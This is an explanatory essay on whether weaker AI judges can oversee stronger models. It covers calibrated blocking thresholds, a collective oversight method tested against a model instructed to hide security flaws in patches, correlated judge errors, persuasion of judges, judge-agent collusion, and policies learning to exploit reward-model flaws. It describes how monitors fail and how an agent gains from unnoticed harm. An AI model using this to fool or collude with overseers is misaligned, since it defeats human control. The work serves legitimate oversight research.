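Passing a case on only helps if a better judge is available. An overseer at the top of the chain has to allow or block the action itself. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Blocking costs F if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × M. The overseer should block when:

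p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should block any action whose probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. That includes an action that is 98% likely to be harmless.

This rule works well with limited understanding because the overseer doesn't have to be sure what the action does, but it does need accurate probabilities near the threshold. Suppose an overseer reports a 0.5% chance of harm for each of 1,000 actions when the true chance is 3%. It allows all of them, because 0.5% is below the threshold. About 30 are harmful, for a total loss of 30 × 99 = 2,970, whereas blocking them all would have led to a loss of 970.

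The overseer might even have ranked every action correctly by risk. Someone who knew its estimates were six times too low could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to about 0.17%. But discovering the size of the error takes many labeled examples, since even a true rate of 3% means only about three harmful actions in 100.

When a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm, errors toward caution do less harm. If the overseer had reported 3% for actions with a true risk of 0.5%, it would have blocked them all, for a loss of 995 instead of the 495 from allowing them. That mistake adds 500 to the loss, compared with 2,000 for the opposite mistake. An overseer that doubts its own estimates therefore has a reason to lean toward blocking.

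How far it should lean depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens over 10,000 actions, using the same costs:

| Harmful actions | Misses | False alarms | Chance that a blocked action is harmful | Total cost with overseer | Total cost if everything is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
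| 100 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 1,485 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% | 599 | 990 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.2% | 510 | 99 |

In the second row, 98% of the blocked actions are harmless, but the overseer is still worth having because the harmful share, 1.8%, is above the 1% threshold. In the last row, the same overseer results in five times the loss of having none. It breaks even when about one action in 1,800 is harmful.

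The calculation also assumes that the overseer keeps catching 90% of harmful actions however many false alarms it raises. If people have to review each blocked action and nearly every one is harmless, they may start approving them without looking. If they approve half of the blocked actions this way, only 45% of the harmful ones are stopped.

### Measuring risk against doing nothing

An overseer that can't estimate the probability of harm might still notice when an action would change a lot. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this idea to make an agent cautious when its designers have given it the wrong goal. They call their method attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing:

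penalty = sum over other goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

For example, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make any of the products that needed it. This hurts many possible goals, probably including the one its designers really wanted. The other goals can therefore be chosen at random. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

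The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Suppose the robot expects its operators to switch it off unless it hides. Hiding would greatly increase what the robot could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Someone still has to choose the penalty's weight, and the agent may do damage if it is too low or nothing at all if it is too high. Conformal decision theory adjusts such a setting automatically as results come in. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated robot crossing a busy area. The robot gave pedestrians more room after coming too close and less after keeping well clear. The method limits the average loss over time even if its predictions are poor or the situation changes. It requires only that some setting be cautious enough to keep losses below the target once the robot has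 had time to respond.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight, step by step

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine the two ideas so that several weak overseers can restrain a stronger agent. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them must be a safe default, such as doing nothing.
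2. Each overseer scores every action, for example by how safe it looks.
3. For each action, the method adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the default. This sum is the penalty.
4. The method multiplies the penalty by a caution level, λ, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness, and picks the action with the highest total.
5. After the action, the method raises λ if harm occurred and lowers it slightly if not.

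Suppose a coding agent proposes a thorough patch, a modest patch and the default. Three overseers give the default safety scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. They give the thorough patch 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so its penalty is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. The modest patch has a penalty of 0.1. The last three columns show each action's total at three levels of caution:

| Action | Usefulness | Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
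|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough patch | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.70** | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| Modest patch | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | **0.60** | 0.30 |
| Default | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The method picks the thorough patch at λ = 0.5 and the modest patch at λ = 1. At λ = 4, the modest patch and the default are tied, and ties go to the default.

The update after each outcome is:

new λ = old λ + step × (harm − target)

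Harm is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, one harmful outcome raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.095. A harmless outcome lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless outcomes to cancel one harmful one.

Suppose the same three options come up every time, and the thorough patch always does harm while the modest one never does. Starting from λ = 0.5, the method picks the thorough patch, and λ rises to 0.595. It picks the same patch again, and λ rises to 0.69. Above 0.6, the method picks the modest patch. After 19 harmless modest patches, λ is back at 0.595 and the method picks the thorough patch again. From then on, it does harm once in every 20 decisions, which is the 5% target.

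The method controls how often harm occurs, but it never identifies the thorough patch as always harmful. It keeps allowing harm up to the target rate even when a harmless alternative is available.

The proof that the method reaches its target is short. Each update adds step × (harm − target) to λ, so after n decisions:

average harm = target + (final λ − starting λ) / (step × n)

Once λ reaches the level where the default always wins, no more harm occurs, and λ can only fall. This limits how high λ can rise, so the last term shrinks toward zero as n grows. In the example, λ can't exceed 4.1. If λ starts at zero, the worst-case bound on average harm is 46% after 100 decisions, 9.1% after 1,000 and 5.4% after 10,000. A larger step would tighten these bounds.

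The proof only requires the overseers to score every risky action at least slightly differently from the default, in either direction, so even random scores would nearly always meet this requirement. But how well the overseers understand the actions affects how much useful work gets done. If they barely distinguish harmful actions from the default, λ has to be very high to stop the harm, and a λ that high also stops most harmless actions.

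The penalty also treats approval and disapproval alike, so it would rise if all three overseers thought an action was much safer than the default. Turner and colleagues had a reason to penalize gains in an agent's abilities, but it isn't clear why an overseer's approval should count against an action.

### Weak reviewers and a coding agent

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch for each problem, with the minimal patch as the default. In about half the cases, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project.

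The last column of the table is a comparison calculated from the study's results. It shows how many problems a random mixture of thorough and minimal patches would solve with the same rate of flawed patches:

| Target | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved | Solved by a random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
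| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method stayed close to most of its targets, but at the 5% target the agent solved half as many problems as it did without oversight. The method also did little better than chance. Someone who ignored the reviewers and used the thorough patch on a random one in 11 problems would also deploy flawed patches 5% of the time, and would solve only about two fewer problems out of 300.

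Reviewers who could reliably spot the flaws would have done far better. If flawed and clean patches solved problems equally often, using every clean thorough patch and the default elsewhere would solve about 20% of the problems without letting any flaws through. The targets were therefore met mainly because of the feedback and the default, so meeting them is weak evidence about the reviewers' judgment.

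Using ten reviewers may also help less than it seems to. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 models and a 5% target, 7.1% of deployed patches were flawed with one reviewer and 4.7% with ten. Part of this improvement could come from adding up ten scores, which makes the penalties about ten times larger and so makes the method cautious sooner. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between panel members that were all the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging ten such judges reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.05 independent ones.

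The feedback did help when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotage attempts from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a 5% target. During that period, 6.1% of the deployed patches were flawed, compared with 18.2% under a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted over time.

In a simpler version of the experiment, about 30% of the tasks included a flawed patch, and the target was again 5%. The method stopped 79% of the sabotage attempts but chose the default on 66% of all tasks. Even if it chose the default on every task with a flawed patch, it must also have chosen it on about half of the tasks where all the patches were clean.

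### Ethical choices in text games

The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, while five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The default was whichever available action broke the fewest ethical rules. The table shows average results over ten runs of 100 steps. A violation counts only if the player could have avoided it:

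| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

At the 5% target, the player kept about 73% of its unrestrained reward in both games. At 15%, it lost no reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but lost a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Violation rates slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, probably because 100 steps were too few for early mistakes to average out.

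This is weaker evidence for oversight by less capable models than it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also played the games, identified the violations in separate calls. Its labels determined which action was the safe default and when λ should rise, while the weaker models supplied only the penalties.

### A safe default, visible harm and room for failure

The method's guarantee depends on the default being safe. That assumption is reasonable for a coding agent that can leave a program unchanged, but much less so for an agent that runs a ventilator or responds to a cyberattack, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. If the default does harm 8% of the time and nothing else is safer, no level of caution can meet a 5% target. λ would keep rising, and the agent would keep choosing the default.

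Someone also has to find out whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the method tolerates delayed reports and random errors in them, but it doesn't correct for harm that regularly goes unnoticed. If people discover only half of the harmful actions, the method will settle at a *discovered* harm rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%. A hidden security flaw might go undiscovered for years, and each apparently harmless outcome lowers λ in the meantime. An agent that wants to avoid restraint therefore benefits from causing harm that nobody will notice. The SWE-bench test avoided this problem because the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged.

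Finally, the method works only if it can fail and recover, because when λ starts too low, only actual harm can raise it. Starting with a very high λ prevents early failures, but every harmless outcome then lowers it until the agent begins taking risks again. Setting the target to 0% stops λ from ever falling, but the first harmful action still happens if λ starts too low, and nobody knows in advance how high it needs to start.

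A 5% rate of minor coding faults may be acceptable, but it makes no sense as a target for disasters that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions. For an irreversible action, the overseer must judge beforehand whether the probability of harm exceeds a very low threshold. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about one in a million, and no overseer can check its calibration at that level from a few hundred labeled examples. The remaining options are to understand the action better or to forbid every action of that kind, including the useful ones.

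## Is a weaker judge harder to bias, persuade or corrupt?

An AI judge can share the agent's mistakes, favor systems like itself, be talked out of an objection, or have an interest in the outcome. A skilled food inspector can still approve an unsafe kitchen for the same reasons. She may have learned the same mistaken rule about storing rice as the chef, or prefer kitchens run like her own. The chef may talk her out of a complaint, or she may own a share of the restaurant.

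Capability affects bias, persuasion and corruption differently. More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. They are less swayed by an agent's similarity to them, but they defend their own wrong answers more often. Larger judges aren't much harder to persuade, though reasoning before giving a verdict may help. A judge's motives don't depend on its capability, but a capable judge with bad motives can do more damage.

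### Why a less accurate judge can catch more mistakes

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. Each judge works out its own answer and rejects the agent's answer if the two differ:

| Judge | Judge's own mistakes | Agent's mistakes caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, same blind spots as the agent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Accurate, independent | 50 | 95 | 45 |
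| Less accurate, independent | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The less accurate judge makes twice as many mistakes as the judge in the first row but catches 40 more of the agent's mistakes. When the judge and the agent share a wrong answer, the judge approves it, which is a false acceptance. The less accurate judge also raises 90 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a false acceptance is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

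How many mistakes two models share depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a judge gets 10% of questions wrong and the stronger model it oversees gets 5% wrong, both will be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their mistakes are independent. If the judge also makes every mistake the stronger model makes, both will be wrong on 5%. The judge then misses ten times as many of the model's mistakes, even though its own accuracy is the same.

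### Stronger models' mistakes are more alike

Two highly accurate models often agree even if they have nothing else in common, because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

For example, suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and they would pick the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those, or 3%. They would therefore agree on 52% of the questions by chance.

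Now suppose both models are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, with the same wrong answer on 16 of the 20. They agree on 76% of the questions, which is 24 points above chance. The most they could score above chance is 48 points, so their similarity is 24 / 48 = 0.5. If they had picked different wrong answers on all 20, their similarity would be only 0.17. An older measure counts any question that both models get wrong as agreement, so it would give the same score in both cases.

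The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option. If one model gives two options 80% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

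Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend across more than 350 models. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

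Newer models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of different Gemini models.

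Panels of such judges therefore contain less evidence than their size suggests. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

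### What a weaker second judge adds

If strong judges share blind spots, a weak judge might notice what they miss. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and five small open-weight ones, compared with 0.44 among six frontier judges.

The benefit is smaller than these correlations suggest. The frontier judges averaged 89% accuracy and the small ones 66%. Putting those averages into the formula for shared mistakes shows what a second judge would do with 1,000 of a frontier judge's verdicts, 110 of them wrong:

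| Second judge | Wrong verdicts it disagrees with | Right verdicts it disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge | 55 | 55 |
| A small judge | 62 | 292 |

The small judge catches slightly more mistakes but raises over five times as many false alarms. A company that can investigate every disagreement might accept that. For other companies, the judge's independence doesn't make up for this much inaccuracy.

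Voting gives a similar result. Adding the five small judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, where the frontier judges had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the panel of three.

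A second reviewer also has to be capable enough to find errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better on its own than Claude did reviewing its own work. The experiment was small and its records had gaps, so the results are only suggestive.

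Even a judge of a different kind may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of JEV, the commercial judge that returns a verdict without written reasoning. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed with each other.

Choosing a judge from another model family helps less than people often assume. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether a claim was true. Pairing probes from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company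 would learn more from testing particular pairs than from knowing that they come from different families.

Such tests normally need trusted labels, but contradictions reveal some shared errors without them. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share a mistake. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Checking for contradictions finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because at least one judge rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself. A judge trained to be consistent would contradict itself less often, so this check would find fewer of its errors.

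### Favoring similar systems

A company might avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided an objective measure of their accuracy.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B had done better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

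The 0.84 correlation overstates the bias, because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more deserving of high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones, so the weaker judges were more biased on this measure.

Much of this bias could consist of shared mistakes rather than favoritism. A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own beliefs, so a wrong answer that matches those beliefs looks right. Goel and colleagues also note that they showed correlation, not causation, since nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

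Self-preference can also be justified, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own solution to a math problem over another, and exactly one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time.

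When the judge's own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Stronger models showed more of this harmful self-preference than weaker ones. But they also had fewer wrong answers, so they could still do less harm overall. For example, a strong judge that is wrong on 50 problems and picks its own answer on 86% of them makes 43 bad choices, while a weak judge that is wrong on 300 and picks its own answer on half of them makes 150. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

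The effect of capability depends on whose work the model is checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training that improved a model's reasoning strengthened both tendencies. This may be partly because reasoning models check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, so the mistakes that remained had already passed a check by the same model.

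Some of the effect appears to be specific to a model's own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on medical questions about images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for each model's general leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar leniency in models that monitor actions they have just taken.

A weaker judge has an advantage over the agent checking itself, but only if it comes from a different model family. A strong judge from another family will usually be better than both the weaker judge and the agent checking itself.

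### Talking a judge round

A judge can reach the right verdict and then be persuaded to abandon it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as a claim that an expert had validated the answer, to wrong solutions of math problems. All 14 judges gave higher scores to at least some of these solutions. An appeal to the judge's past decisions raised scores the most.

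The larger judges were not much harder to persuade. On one set of wrong solutions, that appeal raised the average score by 3.4% with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge and by 5.1% with the 72-billion-parameter version. These effects were small, since even the larger judge's average rose only from 3.51 to 3.69 out of 5. Its more serious fault was scoring wrong solutions that high without the appeal.

Conversation makes judges even less reliable. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, using cases where judges were likely to be unsure. After giving each verdict, the judge faced up to ten turns of challenges. Repeatedly telling it that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. An AI persuader that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. Most changes were from right to wrong.

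A judge's stability under ordinary conditions didn't predict its resistance to pressure. When the researchers repeated the question or changed trivial details, Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its verdicts, the lowest rate of the nine judges. Under sustained pressure, it changed 44%. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most robust judge on six of the 14 tasks.

Reasoning may explain the results of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) better than model size does. The researchers turned reasoning off for the GPT and Claude models but left it on for both Gemini models and one version of Grok, and those three models were the most robust on 13 of the 14 tasks. The results therefore don't establish that lighter models resist persuasion better. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder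 to persuade.

How easily a judge is misled depends partly on how it compares with whoever is arguing. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model make a decision after reading the opinions of five others, some of which argued for a wrong answer. More capable opponents misled the judge more. Qwen2.5 14B resisted arguments from the 7-billion-parameter version better than arguments from models its own size. In several tasks, opponents from the Qwen family misled a Qwen judge more than GPT-4o did, so models may also be more persuasive to judges from their own family.

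The stronger judges in this test mostly kept their accuracy against one or two opponents, while Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with just one. Once the opponents had a majority, the stronger judges' accuracy fell more steeply. These models are old by 2026 standards, but a reasoning model in the same role was also vulnerable.

An overseer weaker than its agent is at a disadvantage if the two have to argue. It can avoid the argument by ruling once and not letting the agent reply. Flattery can sway a small language model that reads free text, but not a proof checker.

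### Trusting an older model's motives

The judges discussed so far try to get the answer right. A misaligned judge, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might recognize bad behavior and approve it anyway. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this judge-policy collusion.

The paper's first remedy is bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the next one during training. An older model has a longer record of use, and people have had more time to check it for signs of bad motives. If it is also less capable, it is less likely to be able to carry out a hidden plan or secretly coordinate with the model it is judging.

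The argument holds only if the developers succeeded in aligning the older model. DeepMind's paper acknowledges that bootstrapping helps prevent misalignment but doesn't easily extend to the paper's second line of defense, which is meant to limit harm if prevention fails. If the methods meant to align the new model have failed, they may have failed on its predecessor too.

Critics object that no current model is known to be fully aligned, so the chain lacks a trustworthy first judge. They expect each model to be no better aligned than its judge, and probably worse, because training also rewards behavior that only looks good to the judge. Defenders reply that faults could shrink from one generation to the next. A more capable model can find more of the situations in which a model misbehaves, and developers can then train its successor on them.

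The disagreement is about whether each generation removes more faults than it adds. Suppose the first model has 20 faults and each round of training adds 5. If the judge removes half of the inherited faults each time, the number falls to 15, then 12.5, and settles near 10. If the judge can't see any of the inherited faults because it shares them, the number rises to 25, then 30, and keeps growing. Nobody has measured these rates for real models, and faults that every generation shares would be the hardest to count.

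The evidence on similarity strengthens the critics' case. The obvious choice for a trusted judge is an older model from the same developer, but such a model is also the most likely to share the agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied two leaderboards. On the larger one, models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Lu and colleagues found that judges were too lenient with models from their own family. A developer may therefore have to choose between a judge whose motives it knows well and one whose errors are more independent of the agent's.

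Developers can also take precautions against a judge they don't trust. DeepMind's paper describes a proposal by Buck Shlegeris to paraphrase the agent's output and remove irrelevant details before the judge sees it. The paraphrase would probably destroy any signal the agent had hidden in its choice of words. This makes it harder for the agent and judge to coordinate, but a judge inclined to approve bad behavior could still do so without a signal if it recognized the behavior.

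### What economists know about supervisors

The economist Jean Tirole modeled a similar problem among people in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy but would rather be paid as if it were hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and the worker is willing to pay the supervisor to hide it. The owner therefore has to offer the supervisor at least as much to report it.

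An honest supervisor can be worth more than a more skilled one who takes bribes. Suppose there are 100 faults, and hiding each one is worth $100 to the worker. The skilled supervisor finds 90 of them, and the owner has to match a $100 bribe for each, which costs $9,000. The honest supervisor finds only 65, but the owner doesn't have to outbid any bribes. The 25 extra faults therefore cost the owner $360 each, so the owner should prefer the honest supervisor if an average fault does less than $360 of damage.

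Jacques Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) explains how an employer can gain from knowing less. The threat of dismissal after bad results motivates a worker only if the employer would carry it out. An employer who can easily learn that the worker is talented will be tempted to keep them despite bad results. The worker expects this and puts in less effort.

For example, suppose keeping a job is worth $100 to a worker, and effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of good results from 50% to 90%. If bad results always lead to dismissal, effort raises the chance of keeping the job by 40 percentage points, which is worth $40. If a well-informed employer forgives 80% of bad results, effort raises that chance by only 8 points. That is worth $8, less than the effort costs, so the worker stops trying.

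The same could happen with a judge that understands an agent's excuses. If a coding agent fails a test and explains that the test was unfair, a capable judge may accept the explanation, while a simple program only records the failure. Training against the program would give the agent no reason to practice making excuses, but it would also penalize the agent when the test really was unfair.

The analogy with Crémer's employer is limited, because the employer benefits from ignorance only because it makes a threat credible. A developer can make a threat credible by writing a fixed rule into the software, and can still let a well-informed judge review the results without the power to change them. The threat also works on Crémer's worker because the worker anticipates dismissal and cares about it. Rewards during training can shape an agent's behavior similarly, but it is much less clear that a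 threat would influence an agent already deployed.

Tirole's solution is harder still to apply to AI judges. In his model, the owner knows that the supervisor wants money, and the owner can outbid the worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. A developer may not know a misaligned judge's goals or be able to offer anything that serves them, and the judge can give false reasons for either verdict. Tirole's supervisor and worker also start with separate interests, so they need a bribe to cooperate. Two copies of the same misaligned model might already share a goal, in which case there would be no bribe for the developer to outbid.

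## Does a weak judge stay reliable when a stronger model is trained to please it?

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to each problem, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model writes more and more answers of that kind, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed test becomes a worse measure of its accuracy during training.

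Instead of a language model that gives verdicts, the judge can be a reward model, a network that outputs only a score. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of 2 points, for example, predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. But people compared answers produced before training, and training moves the policy toward answers nobody has compared.

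### How a policy finds the mistakes

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems with seven AI judges. On the policy's own answers, the six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%. Several judges nevertheless accepted some answers that contained no mathematics at all. Whether training finds such a flaw depends on the policy as well as the judge:

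exposure = answers per training step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the judge misses 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that the judge always misses but that appears in only 0.1% of answers is rewarded about once every four steps.

The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it began with the flaw that had the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The researchers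 had to plant the flaws in the policy's training data because only 19 of its 174,760 earlier answers contained any. Their results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy learns to exploit first than of how often such exploitation happens in practice.

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, reinforces each answer in proportion to its score minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, but only 0.54 if six are accepted. On a hard problem, a flawed answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one in its group to be rewarded. An unreliable judge is therefore most dangerous on problems that the policy can rarely solve.

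### Real quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimized further and further against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized a policy against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

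Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original. These formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

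Best-of-n: change = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: change = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 6 answers improves the gold score by about 0.74. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 answers. With 22,000 answers the gain falls back to 0.75, so nearly all of the extra searching has found answers that fool the reward model.

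Noise explains part of the shortfall, because the reward model often happened to overrate the answer it scored highest. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. But noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping.

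Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave better results and were harder to over-optimize. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same distance d, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. This is some evidence that a stronger policy doesn't automatically exploit a given judge faster, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

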